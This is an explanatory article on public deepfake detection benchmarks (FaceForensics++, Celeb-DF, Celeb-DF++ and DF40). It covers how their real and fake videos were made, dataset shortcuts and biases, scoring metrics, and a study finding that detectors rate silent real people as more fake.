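# Public deepfake benchmark datasets: generators, real-image sources and bias

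## How a deepfake benchmark is built and scored

A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording that machine learning has produced or altered so convincingly that people may take it for a record of something real. According to *Deepfake Detection* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2022), the word dates from 2017, when a Reddit user named "deepfakes" published code that swapped one person's face for another's. Researchers have since broadened the term. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any media that create "a credible false impression about who did what, when, or where" with substantial help from AI.

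A deepfake detector is a program, nearly always a neural network, that scores how likely an image or video is to be fake. Developers train it on real and fake examples. Public benchmark datasets supply those examples, plus a held-back portion for comparing detectors. The best known include FaceForensics++ and Celeb-DF, whose real videos come from YouTube; DF40, which contains fakes made by forty methods; OpenForensics, which puts new faces into web photographs; DGM4, a collection of altered news photographs and captions; and GenImage, which combines fully generated images with photographs from the ImageNet collection.

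### Four kinds of forgery

"Deepfake" covers several different operations, and Gazis and colleagues blame many real-world failures on treating detection as a single uniform problem. For faces, *DF40* (Yan, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses a four-way division that has become common.

| Family | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face swapping (FS) | The identity changes; pose and expression stay | A film scene in which the actor now has a politician's face |
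| Face reenactment (FR) | The identity stays; expression, head pose or lips follow another video, an audio track or a text | A real interview with a mayor, whose lips now match a speech the mayor never gave |
| Entire face synthesis (EFS) | The whole face image is new, with no original photograph behind it | A profile picture of a person who does not exist |
| Face editing (FE) | One attribute of an existing face changes | A photograph of a woman of thirty, altered to make her look sixty |

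A generator is any method or program that produces or alters the fake. It need not use a neural network. FaceSwap, one of the older generators, relies on facial landmarks and ordinary computer graphics.

Generators differ in how much of the picture they make. The early face swappers used an autoencoder, a network with one shared encoder and a separate decoder for each of two people. The encoder reduces a face to features such as expression that do not depend on identity, and the other person's decoder turns those features into that person's face. Because this produces only a face, software then blends it into the scene by masking off the facial region, pasting in the generated face, and blurring and smoothing the border.

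Some detectors look for little besides that border, so they have nothing to find when the generator makes the whole picture. An EFS image needs no blending because there is no original to paste into. Many reenactment programs also generate the full frame, though Wav2Lip, a popular lip-sync program, alters only the mouth region. Some face swaps are blended, but newer swappers such as SimSwap generate the background along with the face, as Yan and colleagues point out in the DF40 paper. A dataset made up only of blended swaps therefore trains detectors on only one way of making a swap.

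Most recent generators are either generative adversarial networks (GANs) or diffusion models. A GAN trains two networks against each other, one to make images and the other to tell them from real ones. A diffusion model learns to remove noise that has been gradually added to real images, which lets it turn pure noise into a new image step by step.

### How a dataset comes together, and where bias gets in

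Training pushes a detector to use any difference that separates the fake examples from the real ones. Suppose a researcher collects 100 real photographs, all JPEG files, and generates 100 fakes, all saved as PNG files. The rule "PNG means fake" scores 100%. If the researcher then converts the fakes to JPEG, the same rule labels every file real and scores 50%, no better than random guessing.

File format is a shortcut here, meaning a feature that separates real from fake images within a dataset but has nothing to do with forgery. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes the same pattern across machine learning. One network recognised cows by the grass around them, and another inferred pneumonia from a hospital's metal marker on the X-ray. The conversion in the example may not be enough, because the photographs and the fakes could still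 differ in JPEG compression strength, which a network can detect from the pixels. GenImage has this problem, and image size also helps distinguish its real images from its fakes.

Every stage of building a dataset offers chances for something similar.

The **real pool** is the set of authentic images or videos that a dataset uses as its real class and, often, as raw material for its fakes. Builders have taken it from YouTube, consenting actors, crowdsourced recordings and laboratory sessions. The source determines which faces, cameras and lighting count as "real", so a detector may learn to recognise the source instead of detecting forgery. *REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of AI-generated images of all kinds, selected its real pool with unusual care, keeping 2.9 million of 13 million web images. Its quality limits were meant to stop the photographs from being systematically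 sharper or more attractive than the fakes.

**The generators.** Benchmark builders choose which programs generate the fakes and what input to give them. If each fake is made from a real video in the same dataset, the two share a person, a room and a camera, so a detector can't use any of those to tell them apart. *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks* (Yermakov, Cech and colleagues, 2025) found that training on such pairs was essential for avoiding shortcuts. Paired videos can still differ in other ways. *Pulse or Provenance?* (Harraq, 2026) notes that in Celeb-DF++, an enlarged version of Celeb-DF, the real videos run at 30 frames per second while most of the generators output 25. A few datasets instead collect fakes that were already circulating, known as in-the-wild data. WildDeepfake, for example, consists of videos from the internet. Such fakes are closer to real use,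 but they can't be paired with their originals.

**Cropping and compression.** Most face deepfake detectors take cropped frames as input instead of whole videos. Yermakov and colleagues follow a routine that is now close to standard: they take 32 evenly spaced frames, align the largest face in each, enlarge its bounding box by a factor of 1.3, resize the crop to 224 by 224 pixels and save it losslessly. The enlargement factor determines how much hair, background and blending border stays in the crop. Resizing can hide differences in face size but leave differences in sharpness, because a small face enlarged to 224 pixels looks softer than a large one reduced to it. Compression also changes the images, and FaceForensics++ comes in raw, lightly compressed and heavily compressed versions. Samples that share a pool of real images and its processing form a data domain, such as "the FaceForensics++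 domain".

A benchmark's creators must decide which images to label real and which fake. Phones complicate this decision because they now merge several exposures and remove noise with neural networks before the owner sees the picture. *LAION-Mobile* (von Stryk and Keuper, 2026), a collection of about a million smartphone photographs, counts such a picture as real if a camera captured a physical scene, and as fake only if a generative model synthesised its content. If all the real photographs in a dataset predate this kind of processing, a detector trained on it isn't trained to make this distinction and may flag ordinary phone pictures as fake.

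Finally, the builders divide the data into a training set and a test set. A random division can put the same person in both. *DEEPFAKE CLI* (2022) reached 99% accuracy with a random division of the DFDC dataset, which has roughly 124 videos for each person, but its developers then realised that the model had been learning the faces. *Implicit Identity Leakage* (2022) reports that networks trained only to tell real from fake also encoded who was in the picture. A clean split keeps each real video and every fake made from it in the same set, as in the experiments in *Suppressing Forgery-Specific Shortcuts for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (2026). Gushchin and colleagues likewise keep each photograph with the three or four fakes made from its description, because near-copies in both sets would inflate the results.

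### What the scores measure

In a toy test, a detector scores three fakes 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three real images 0.45, 0.2 and 0.1.

Accuracy at a threshold is the share of samples the detector classifies correctly at a given cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, the detector misses the fake that scored 0.4 and gets the other five samples right, for an accuracy of 83%.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", needs no cut-off. It is the chance that a random fake gets a higher "fake" score than a random real sample. The toy test has nine fake-real pairs, and the fake scores higher in eight of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.45), so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. The curve plots the true positive rate (TPR), the share of fakes caught, against the false positive rate, the share of real samples wrongly flagged, as the cut-off moves. *SynthForensics* (2026) writes the area as AUC = ∫₀¹ TPR(x) dx, where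 x is the false positive rate. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. Below 0.5, real samples tend to get higher "fake" scores than the fakes do.

A detector can have a high AUC but low accuracy. Halving every score in the toy test leaves the AUC at 0.89, because the order does not change. But every score then falls below 0.5, so the detector labels every sample real and accuracy drops to 50%. In practice, the detector LASTED had an AUC of 0.81 on the hardest part of REALIS but caught only 12% of the fakes at the usual cut-off of 0.5.

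Moving the cut-off helps only if the data used to set it resemble the data the detector will be used on. Von Stryk and Keuper tested twelve detectors on real phone photographs, setting each cut-off where false alarms and missed fakes were equally common on a reference dataset. With older GAN images as the reference, several detectors flagged 11% of the photographs or fewer as fake. With recent AI images, the same detectors flagged between 17% and 91%.

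Accuracy is also misleading when one class is much larger than the other. The Celeb-DF++ test set has 178 real videos and 5,240 fakes, so a program that always answers "fake" would have 97% accuracy but an AUC of 0.5. This is the main reason most deepfake papers use AUC as their main metric, and *Cross-Branch Orthogonality for Improved Generalization in Face Deepfake Detection* (2025) gives this reason explicitly.

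Average precision (AP) suits a different task, finding and outlining forged faces in a larger picture. The program returns a list of regions, each with a confidence score, and a region counts as correct if it overlaps a forged face closely enough. To compute AP, one goes down the list from the most confident region and records the precision (the share of regions so far that are correct) each time a new forged face is found. AP is the average of these values over all the forged faces present, counting zero for any face the program never finds. For example, if there are three forged faces and the first, second and fourth regions each match a different one, the AP is (1 + 1 + 0.75) / 3, or about 0.92. Some papers also compute AP for real-or-fake classification, using a list of whole images instead of regions.

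Video detectors can be scored by frame or by video. *DeepfakeBench* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a shared toolkit for training and comparing detectors, scores every frame separately. Yermakov and colleagues average the scores of 32 frames and report one result per video. Frame-level and video-level AUCs are not directly comparable, but papers have often mixed them.

### Same dataset, unseen generator, another dataset

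A score also depends on how much the test data differ from the training data. The easiest test uses held-back samples from the same dataset, with the same real pool and generators. Such a test cannot expose a shortcut. If the researcher with the JPEG and PNG files had kept 20 of each for testing, the rule "PNG means fake" would have scored 100% on those too. Geirhos and colleagues show this with a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than guessing when the shapes moved, because it had learned their positions instead of their shapes.

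A same-dataset test becomes even easier when the same people and source footage appear in both the training and test sets. Harraq found this overlap in the official Celeb-DF and Celeb-DF++ splits. Harraq also found that when researchers use their own protocols that train on test videos and test identities, the AUC of weaker detectors rises by up to 0.30.

A test on an unseen generator keeps the same pool of real images and changes the forgery method. Yan and colleagues ran this test in DeepfakeBench with the four forgery methods of FaceForensics++, holding people and backgrounds constant. Several detectors that were excellent on the method they had trained on did much worse on another.

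In a cross-dataset test, researchers train a detector on one dataset and test it on another. In DeepfakeBench, Xception, a standard image-classification network, was trained on lightly compressed FaceForensics++ videos. Its AUC was 0.96 on the same dataset, 0.83 on the heavily compressed version of the same videos, 0.74 on the second version of Celeb-DF and 0.71 on DFDC. The AUC of newer detectors drops less. A detector from Yermakov and colleagues, which adapts a large pre-trained image model, scored 0.98 on FaceForensics++, 0.96 on Celeb-DF and 0.87 on DFDC. These are per-video scores, so the comparison with Xception somewhat favors the newer detector.

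A cross-dataset test can also produce an AUC below 0.5. A detector that had learned "PNG means fake" would be wrong every time if the second dataset stored its photographs as PNG and its fakes as JPEG. Five of the twelve detectors that von Stryk and Keuper tested ranked a recent mixture of real and AI-generated images worse than chance.

A good cross-dataset score is stronger evidence than a good same-dataset score, but it is not proof, because two datasets that both take their real videos from YouTube may share a shortcut that the detector relies on. A bad score is also hard to interpret, since the real data and the generators usually change together. In DF40, Yan and colleagues separate the two by changing only the type of forgery, then only the data domain, and then both.

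## FaceForensics++ and Celeb-DF: real videos from YouTube

One of the most common cross-dataset tests is to train a detector on FaceForensics++ and test it on Celeb-DF. Both datasets date from 2019.

### A thousand people facing the camera

For *FaceForensics++*, Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues (2019) collected 1,000 real videos and ran four face-manipulation programs on them, which gave 4,000 fakes with more than 1.8 million altered frames. They took clips tagged "face", "newscaster" or "newsprogram" from YouTube-8M, a large catalogue of labelled YouTube videos, and added search results for words such as "interview" and "video blog". They downloaded only videos with a resolution of 480p or better, then tracked the largest face in each with a simple face detector, chosen because the faces it can follow are seldom covered and so are easy to manipulate. Clips needed at least 280 frames because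 most of the programs have to learn from footage of the target. After the team screened the clips by hand, 1,000 sequences with 509,914 frames remained. According to *Face Forensics++ Benchmark Dataset*, a catalogue entry for the data, these were cut from 977 YouTube videos.

Most of these rules reflect the limits of the programs in 2019. In early trials, the programs failed or left strong artefacts unless the face was nearly frontal and uncovered, and face tracking failed once the head turned more than 45 degrees. The "real" class therefore contains the kind of face the programs could handle, and a detector trained on it gets few examples of profiles or of hands in front of mouths. Given the search terms, most of the people in its training videos are probably talking.

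Each fake needs a source video and a target video. In a face swap the source supplies the new face, and in reenactment it supplies only the expression. Rössler and colleagues paired videos of people of the same gender, with similar face sizes and frame rates.

Two of the four programs swap faces. DeepFakes is the autoencoder method that spread through online forums. The team trained a new model for 200,000 steps on each pair of videos, using faces only 64 pixels wide, and then pasted the result into the frame with Poisson image editing, which hides the seam by matching how colours change across the border. FaceSwap fits a 3D template to the landmarks of the face, covers the template with the source's face, projects it onto the target frame, then blends the edges and corrects the colour. It runs on an ordinary processor.

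The other two programs, Face2Face and NeuralTextures, reenact faces. Face2Face builds a 3D model of the target's face from the first frames of the video, then estimates expression, head pose and lighting in every frame. It copies the source's expression, stored as 76 numbers per frame, onto the target's model and renders the face again. NeuralTextures learns a texture for the target's face and a network that turns the texture into an image. Rössler and colleagues let it change only the area around the mouth, because the network would have needed extra input to move the eyes.

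All four programs leave much of the original frame alone. The dataset even comes with masks that mark which pixels each program changed.

Researchers call the lightly compressed version of FaceForensics++ HQ or c23 and the heavily compressed one LQ or c40. The numbers are H.264 video codec settings, and a higher number means more quality loss. The official split has 720 real videos for training, 140 for validation and 140 for testing.

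In 2019, Rössler and colleagues showed 204 participants, mostly computer science students, 60 images each for two to six seconds. Participants correctly labelled 69% of the raw images and 59% of the heavily compressed ones. They recognised only about 32% of the raw NeuralTextures fakes, which is worse than guessing. Given a crop of the face, Xception reached 99% accuracy on raw frames, 96% at c23 and 81% at c40. Given the whole frame, it reached 82% on raw images.

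The team also built a hidden test from 1,000 more videos, which they resized and recompressed in undisclosed ways before picking one difficult frame from each. Rössler and colleagues reported that the accuracy of Xception, the best detector in the paper, dropped to 70% on this test. It correctly classified 96% of the DeepFakes images but only 52% of the real ones. Some of the errors on real images occurred because the program labelled an image fake by default whenever it lost track of the face, but unfamiliar processing alone also caused Xception to misclassify real people as fake.

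### Celeb-DF and the flaws it set out to remove

In *Celeb-DF*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2019) criticized existing datasets because their fakes looked much worse than those circulating online, with blurry faces, visible seams, skin that did not match the neck, and bits of the original face showing at the edges. A detector could score well by spotting such flaws but be of little use against a careful forger.

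Celeb-DF has 590 real clips, averaging about 13 seconds, from YouTube interviews with 59 celebrities. The faces vary widely in size, angle and lighting. The dataset uses celebrities because viewers know their faces and notice when something looks wrong, and because celebrities seemed to be the main targets of deepfakes. Swapping faces between pairs of these celebrities produced 5,639 fakes.

All the fakes come from one pipeline, an improved version of the same autoencoder method as DeepFakes. It has four changes:

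- The generated face is 256 pixels wide, where earlier versions typically produced 64 or 128.
- To reduce colour mismatch, the team randomly shifted the colours of the training faces, so that the network learned to reproduce whatever colours it received. They then matched the finished face to the original with a colour-transfer algorithm.
- Earlier masks were rectangles, or outlines from the eyebrows to the lower lip, and often left a visible edge. Celeb-DF's generator produces more of the area around the face, and the mask follows a smooth line through the cheeks and between lip and chin.
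- To reduce flicker, a Kalman filter (a standard method for smoothing noisy measurements over time) steadies the landmarks from frame to frame.

Li and colleagues measured the improvement with Mask-SSIM, which measures how similar the head in a fake frame is to the head in the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. Celeb-DF scored 0.92 and the DeepFakes part of FaceForensics++ scored 0.81. Swapping in a different person also lowers the score, so the scores are mainly useful for comparing datasets.

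Li and colleagues then ran 13 published versions of detectors on Celeb-DF and six earlier test sets. Celeb-DF was the hardest, with a mean per-frame AUC of about 0.57. Xception, trained on lightly compressed FaceForensics++ videos, had an AUC of 0.997 on the DeepFakes part of that dataset and 0.65 on Celeb-DF. The version trained on raw videos had an AUC of 0.48 on Celeb-DF, slightly worse than guessing. Li and colleagues attribute the difficulty to better-looking fakes. That may well be right, but the real videos also differ between the datasets.

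### How the pair became the usual test

Wang and colleagues write in their 2022 survey that early studies of deepfake detection trained and tested on the same dataset. By then many networks did well at that, and researchers had turned to testing detectors on data they had never seen. The two YouTube datasets suited this because FaceForensics++ had four forgery methods, a fixed split and downloadable trained models, while existing detectors did worst on Celeb-DF. In the first Celeb-DF comparison, four of the 13 models had already been trained on FaceForensics++. Li and colleagues ran the released models unchanged because most teams had not published their training code.

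By 2025, training on the c23 version of FaceForensics++ and testing on Celeb-DF was common enough that Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Celeb-DF++*, called it a widely used protocol. The best AUC in their comparison was 0.96, against 0.65 for Xception in 2019. Better detectors explain only part of that increase, because Xception itself scored 0.74 per frame and 0.82 per video when Li and colleagues tested it again in 2025. Its three published results on this test range from 0.65 to 0.82, partly because they mix per-frame and per-video scores.

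A high score on this "cross-dataset" test also shows less than the name suggests. Every Celeb-DF fake is a blended face swap, made with a refined version of one of the four programs whose output the detector trained on, so the "unseen" forgery method is similar to a familiar one. The reenactment half of FaceForensics++ also changes a face inside an otherwise real frame. Neither dataset contains wholly synthetic faces or output from a diffusion model. Every real clip has passed through YouTube's compression, and nearly all of them probably show someone who knew the camera was there. The test has no video calls and no footage straight from a phone. DF40 reuses real videos from both datasets, so it has some of the same limits.

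### Celeb-DF++: the same real videos, 22 methods

Celeb-DF++ widens the range of forgeries. Li and colleagues kept the 590 real videos and raised the number of fakes to 53,196, made with 22 methods in three scenarios. Eight methods, including the original Celeb-DF pipeline, swap faces, seven reenact them, and seven make "talking faces" by animating a face to match recorded speech. For the talking faces, the team animated the first frame of each real video with speech from VoxCeleb2, a separate collection of recordings. They left out wholly synthetic faces and face editing because those methods mostly work on still images and struggle to stay consistent from frame to frame.

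They tested 24 detectors that had trained on FaceForensics++ at c23. The mean per-video AUC was 0.81 on Celeb-DF and 0.74 on Celeb-DF++. A drop of seven points sounds modest, but it fell very unevenly:

| Detector | Year | Celeb-DF | Celeb-DF++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensics Adapter | 2025 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Effort | 2025 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| ProDet | 2024 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| RECCE | 2022 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
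| Xception | 2019 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| MesoNet | 2018 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

Forensics Adapter came first on Celeb-DF but tenth on Celeb-DF++, behind Xception, a network six years older. ProDet's performance dropped almost as much, and its AUC was 0.44, worse than guessing, on fakes from SadTalker, a talking-face program. Effort held up best, but its AUC was only 0.62 on fakes from LivePortrait, a reenactment program. So for some detectors, the Celeb-DF score mostly measured how well they detected one kind of face swap.

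Li and colleagues write that detectors did better on face swaps because FaceForensics++ consists mainly of swaps, but their own numbers give this little support. By their count, FaceForensics++ has two swapping methods and two reenactment methods. The detectors did fairly well on the original Celeb-DF swaps, with a mean AUC of 0.81, but the eight swapping methods together average 0.73, against 0.75 for reenactment and 0.73 for talking faces. The differences within each scenario are much larger. Mean AUC runs from 0.58 for SimSwap to 0.82 for InSwapper among the swappers, and from 0.59 for SadTalker to 0.86 for IP-LAP among the talking-face programs. A detector's success on some face swaps is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on another swapper.

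In a second experiment, the team trained eight of the detectors on Celeb-DF itself and tested them on the 21 new methods. The mean AUC was only 0.72, although the real videos for training and testing came from the same pool, which should have made the test easier. Harraq has shown that the official splits even share some people. On two of the talking-face programs, EchoMimic and SadTalker, the mean was 0.46. The same eight detectors averaged about 0.76 on the 21 methods when trained on FaceForensics++. Training on four kinds of forgery seems to have helped more than training on a familiar set of real faces, although the two training sets also differ in other ways. Compression at c45, heavier than anything in FaceForensics++, lowered the mean for the detectors trained on Celeb-DF from 0.72 to 0.62.

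The Celeb-DF++ test set reuses the 178 real videos from the Celeb-DF test set. It can therefore show that a detector misses new kinds of fakes, but it offers very little evidence about how often the detector will mistake real videos from other settings for fakes.

### Real people who stop talking

*When Stillness Looks Fake* (Cascone, Cascone and colleagues, November 2026) tested 16 released detectors, all trained using the real videos of FaceForensics++, on recordings of real conversations. The recordings came from Seamless Interaction (99 people in controlled settings), RealTalk (937 participants in two-person conversations from YouTube) and AMI (124 people in meetings, filmed with close-up cameras). None of the faces had been altered, so every "fake" verdict was an error.

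They cut the recordings into four-second windows. A window counted as speaking if the person talked for at least 85% of it, and as non-speaking if the person was silent throughout and for a second on either side. For every pair of one silent and one speaking window from the same person, they checked which got the higher "fake" score, then averaged the results over people. This gives a within-person AUC, where 0.5 means that silence makes no difference. If someone's silent windows score 0.6 and 0.3 and their speaking windows 0.4 and 0.2, the silent window scores higher in three of the four pairs, which gives 0.75. Because each person is compared only with themselves, differences between people in face, skin tone, camera or lighting can't produce the effect.

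On RealTalk, all 16 detectors rated people as more fake when they were silent, and 14 of the 16 did so on each of the other two collections. The size of this effect varied widely. RealForensics, which examines about a second of mouth movement at a time, reached 0.86 on RealTalk, while FTCN was barely above chance at 0.52. Detectors that combine several frames generally had the largest values. One of these, DFD-FCG, has an AUC of 0.95 on Celeb-DF and scored 0.76 here.

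Cascone and colleagues set each detector's cut-off to flag 5% of RealTalk's windows overall. The typical detector then flagged 7.4% of silent windows and 2.8% of speaking ones.

Silence itself is not what the detectors respond to, since most of them have no access to sound. The researchers measured how much the mouth moves as

M = log( fps / (T − 1) × Σ |aₜ₊₁ − aₜ| ),

where aₜ is the area inside the lips in frame t, scaled by the distance between the eyes, T is the number of frames and fps is the frame rate. Accounting for M removed a median of 67% of the score gap between silent and speaking windows on RealTalk, 61% on Seamless and 49% on AMI. That is a correlation, so they also ran an intervention. They took the fakes in the Celeb-DF++ test set and re-animated only the lips, once with a still mouth and once with twice the natural movement. DFD-FCG caught 93.5% of the fakes with still mouths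 and 50.3% of those with doubled movement. For TALL, another detector that looks at several frames together, the figures were 72.3% and 29.0%. When the mouth stayed still but wide open, detection remained high, which points to movement as the cue. A forger could exploit this with software that already exists.

Cascone and colleagues base their explanation on how FaceForensics++ was made. Three of its four programs reduce mouth movement. Across the training set, the lips in fake clips open and close at about 79% of the rate in real clips. The reduction is largest for DeepFakes and close to zero for FaceSwap, which does not generate a new mouth. Still mouths are also very rare among the real clips, as one would expect from a search for newscasters, interviews and video blogs. The mouth in a typical silent window from RealTalk moves less than in all but about ten of the 2,142 real training clips.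 A network trained on this material can therefore learn to treat a still mouth as a sign of forgery.

To test the idea, they retrained DFD-FCG with the same real videos and different fakes. With only DeepFakes, Face2Face or NeuralTextures in training, the within-person AUC on RealTalk was between 0.77 and 0.78, about the same as with all four methods. With only FaceSwap it was 0.52. FaceSwap differs from the other programs in many ways, so they also tried keeping all four methods and choosing fakes by how well the mouth movement had survived. Training on the fakes with the most dampened mouth movement gave 0.80, and training on the most faithful ones gave 0.70. The remaining penalty is consistent with the shortage of quiet real people, which neither experiment changed. This is good evidence that the training fakes shape the bias, but it comes from a single detector, and fakes with dampened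 mouth movement may also differ from the others in rendering quality.

Scores on FaceForensics++ don't reveal that detectors rate silent people as more fake, because its test set has the same imbalance. For eight detectors, the researchers built an alternative final layer that used speech labels from RealTalk to cancel this penalty. It worked for seven of them, but the AUC on FaceForensics++ changed by 0.0012 or less for seven of the eight, about as much as it varies between two training runs of the same detector. They also retrained each detector's final layer 285 times on FaceForensics++ alone, using different settings. For every detector, the version with the best test score still rated silent people as more fake.

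They then tried a correction that needs no speech labels. It subtracts a term from the detector's score s₀:

s(x) = s₀(x) − wᵀ(x − μ).

Here x is the list of numbers that the detector passes to its final layer, and μ is the average of x over the FaceForensics++ training data. The researchers chose the weights w to cancel the link between score and mouth movement within each person while changing the FaceForensics++ scores as little as possible. They fitted w on 323 RealTalk participants. The method suits 14 of the 16 detectors.

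On 290 other people from RealTalk, the median within-person AUC fell from 0.66 to 0.49, and 12 of the 14 detectors landed between 0.45 and 0.55. The medians were also close to 0.5 on Seamless (0.54) and AMI (0.48), but individual detectors erred in both directions, and only three landed in that range on Seamless and six on AMI. One detector trained on DF40's reenactment fakes stayed at 0.78 on Seamless. Another, trained on DF40's face swaps, fell to 0.30 on AMI, so it now penalised people for speaking. A correction fitted on one set of conversations therefore needs refitting, or at least checking, before use on another.

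Even on RealTalk, the correction improved the rankings but did not eliminate the gap in false alarms between silent and speaking windows. At the cut-off that flags 5% of FaceForensics++'s real videos, the median gap shrank from 10.6 percentage points to 3.9, and eight of the 14 detectors still flagged silent people significantly more often. The correction hardly changed the AUC on Celeb-DF, with a median loss of 0.002, so the usual test barely reveals whether a detector has this bias. However, the correction made all 14 detectors worse at catching fakes that copy a silent person's movements onto somebody else's face, with median losses of 8 to 9 percentage points for the two forgery programs tested.

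## DF40: forty generators applied to a few sets of real faces

Celeb-DF++ adds new kinds of fakes to one set of YouTube videos. A year earlier, Yan and colleagues had done much the same in DF40 with two sets, the real videos of FaceForensics++ and Celeb-DF. DF40 contains more than 100,000 fake video clips and more than a million fake images, made by forty generators. Thirty-one of the forty worked from both sets.

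DF40 was designed to fix a weakness in the usual test, in which the people, the footage and the forgery program all change at once. If the same program has made fakes from both sets of videos, a researcher can change one thing at a time.

### The forty methods

| Family | Type | Methods (year) | Real source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FS | Reenacts the face, then swaps it with a mask | FSGAN (2019) | FaceForensics++ and Celeb-DF |
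| FS | Computer graphics | FaceSwap | FaceForensics++ and Celeb-DF |
| FS | Networks that separate identity from the rest of the picture | SimSwap (2021), UniFace (2022), BlendFace (2023), e4s (2023), FaceDancer (2023) | FaceForensics++ and Celeb-DF |
| FS | Lightweight network for phones | MobileSwap (2022) | FaceForensics++ and Celeb-DF |
| FS | Single-frame swapper used in the app Roop | InSwapper | FaceForensics++ and Celeb-DF |
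| FS | Autoencoder software | DeepFaceLab (2023) | UADFV |
| FR | Driven by another image | FOMM (2019), MRAA (2021), OneShot (2021), PIRender (2021), TPSMM (2022), LIA (2022), DaGAN (2022), MCNet (2023), HyperReenact (2023) | FaceForensics++ and Celeb-DF |
| FR | Driven by facial landmarks | FS_vid2vid (2019) | FaceForensics++ and Celeb-DF |
| FR | Driven by speech | Wav2Lip (2020), SadTalker (2023) | FaceForensics++ and Celeb-DF |
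| FR | Driven by text | HeyGen | VFHQ |
| EFS | GAN | StyleGAN2 (2019), StyleGAN3 (2021), VQGAN (2021), StyleGAN-XL (2022) | Fine-tuned on FaceForensics++ and Celeb-DF |
| EFS | Diffusion | DDPM (2020), Stable Diffusion 2.1 (2022), RDDM (2023), DiT-XL/2 (2023), PixArt-α (2024), SiT-XL/2 (2024) | Fine-tuned on FaceForensics++ and Celeb-DF |
| EFS | Commercial image service | Midjourney 6 | FFHQ |
| EFS | Website showing GAN faces | WhichFaceIsReal | FFHQ |
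| FE | GAN | StarGAN (2018), StarGANv2 (2020), StyleCLIP (2021) | CelebA |
| FE | GAN, after finding the code that reproduces a photograph | e4e (2021) | CelebA (disputed) |
| FE | Diffusion | CollabDiff (2023) | CelebA |

The years come from the DF40 paper, except for SimSwap's. The paper dates SimSwap to 2019, but the SimSwap preprint appeared in 2021. The paper gives no year for software without a publication. It also lists Stable Diffusion 2.1 as a GAN, although it is a diffusion model.

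The less familiar sources include UADFV, a small early deepfake dataset, and VFHQ, a collection of high-quality face videos. FFHQ contains 70,000 sharp portraits from the photo site Flickr, and CelebA contains more than 200,000 pictures of celebrities.

Yan and colleagues define the four families with a simple notation. A face is x(i, a, b), where i is the person's identity, a is content that doesn't depend on identity, such as pose and expression, and b is external attributes such as hair and age. With t for the target picture and s for whatever supplies the change:

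- Face swapping turns x(iₜ, aₜ, bₜ) into x(iₛ, aₜ, bₜ).
- Reenactment turns it into x(iₜ, aₛ, bₜ).
- Editing turns it into x(iₜ, aₜ, bₛ).
- Whole-face synthesis starts from random noise and produces a new i, a and b.

DF40's documentation is inconsistent about what the dataset contains. The project page lists 12 reenactment and 10 synthesis methods, which together with 10 swapping and 5 editing methods makes only 37 of the 40. The missing three are probably HeyGen, Midjourney and WhichFaceIsReal, because without them the reenactment and synthesis families have 12 and 10 members. The paper's list gives the source of e4e, an editing method, as FaceForensics++ and Celeb-DF and marks it as usable for training, but the code repository gives the source as CelebA. The repository is probably right, because the paper elsewhere puts all five editing methods in its test-only group, and the download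 has no separate FaceForensics++ and Celeb-DF folders for e4e.

### Two shared pools and nine separate test sets

DF40 keeps the official FaceForensics++ split, so each method has fakes made from the 720 real training videos. From Celeb-DF it uses only the test portion, which has 178 real videos and 340 fakes. It takes the pairs of people in those 340 fakes and adds each pair in reverse, which gives 680 fakes per face-swapping or reenactment method. The released training files come only from FaceForensics++, and the Celeb-DF half is for testing.

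This gives a grid of 31 methods by two pools, so a researcher can vary either the method or the pool while holding the other fixed.

The other nine methods are outside the grid because each appears with only one real source. Suppose a detector has an AUC of 0.90 on familiar face swaps and 0.55 on the Midjourney set. Midjourney's faces may be convincing, or the detector may be flagging the real photographs because its training data included nothing like sharp Flickr portraits. Separating these explanations would require Midjourney faces paired with a second set of real pictures, which DF40 does not include. WhichFaceIsReal helps a little because its real photographs also come from FFHQ. All five editing programs are paired with CelebA, so a low score on editing could equally result from the detector misclassifying CelebA's real photographs.

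Yan and colleagues call these nine sets the "unknown" domains and intend them to imitate real use, where the people and the program are both new. The sets can do this, but because both change at once, they can't show why a detector failed.

### What fine-tuning the synthesis models controls for

Face swaps and reenactments start from a real video, so they inherit its people and lighting. Models that generate whole faces have no source video. Without further training, Stable Diffusion would produce faces that look like its training images, and a detector could tell them from YouTube frames by style. DF40 therefore fine-tuned ten synthesis models, continuing the training of each on real faces from FaceForensics++ or Celeb-DF before generating any fakes. The resulting fakes resemble the real faces in the kind of people, framing and lighting.

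Most people who want a fake portrait would instead type a description into a ready-made model or adapt one to photographs of a particular person. A high score on DF40's synthetic faces is therefore evidence that a detector recognises traces of certain kinds of model when those models imitate interview footage, but weaker evidence that it recognises them when people use the models normally.

Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on FaceForensics++ is a different model from Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on Celeb-DF, so a test meant to change only the footage also changes the generator slightly.

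Some differences in processing between the real and fake images probably remain too. The real frames went through video compression and the synthetic images did not, although a model trained on compressed frames may reproduce some compression artefacts. All six detectors that the team trained on synthetic faces had an AUC of 0.999 on held-out synthetic faces from the same pool. Synthetic faces may be that easy to recognise, but a remaining difference in processing would produce the same result.

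### Changing the forgery, the footage, or both

Yan and colleagues ran four sets of tests, which they call protocols. The first keeps the FaceForensics++ pool and changes the family of forgery. The second moves to Celeb-DF, where the family may stay the same or change too. These are the per-frame AUCs for Xception:

| Trained on (FaceForensics++) | FaceForensics++ swaps | FaceForensics++ reenactment | FaceForensics++ synthesis | Celeb-DF swaps | Celeb-DF reenactment | Celeb-DF synthesis |
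|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps | 0.991 | 0.892 | 0.810 | 0.922 | 0.657 | 0.642 |
| Reenactment | 0.838 | 0.996 | 0.670 | 0.481 | 0.857 | 0.369 |
| Synthesis | 0.665 | 0.807 | 0.999 | 0.586 | 0.594 | 0.983 |

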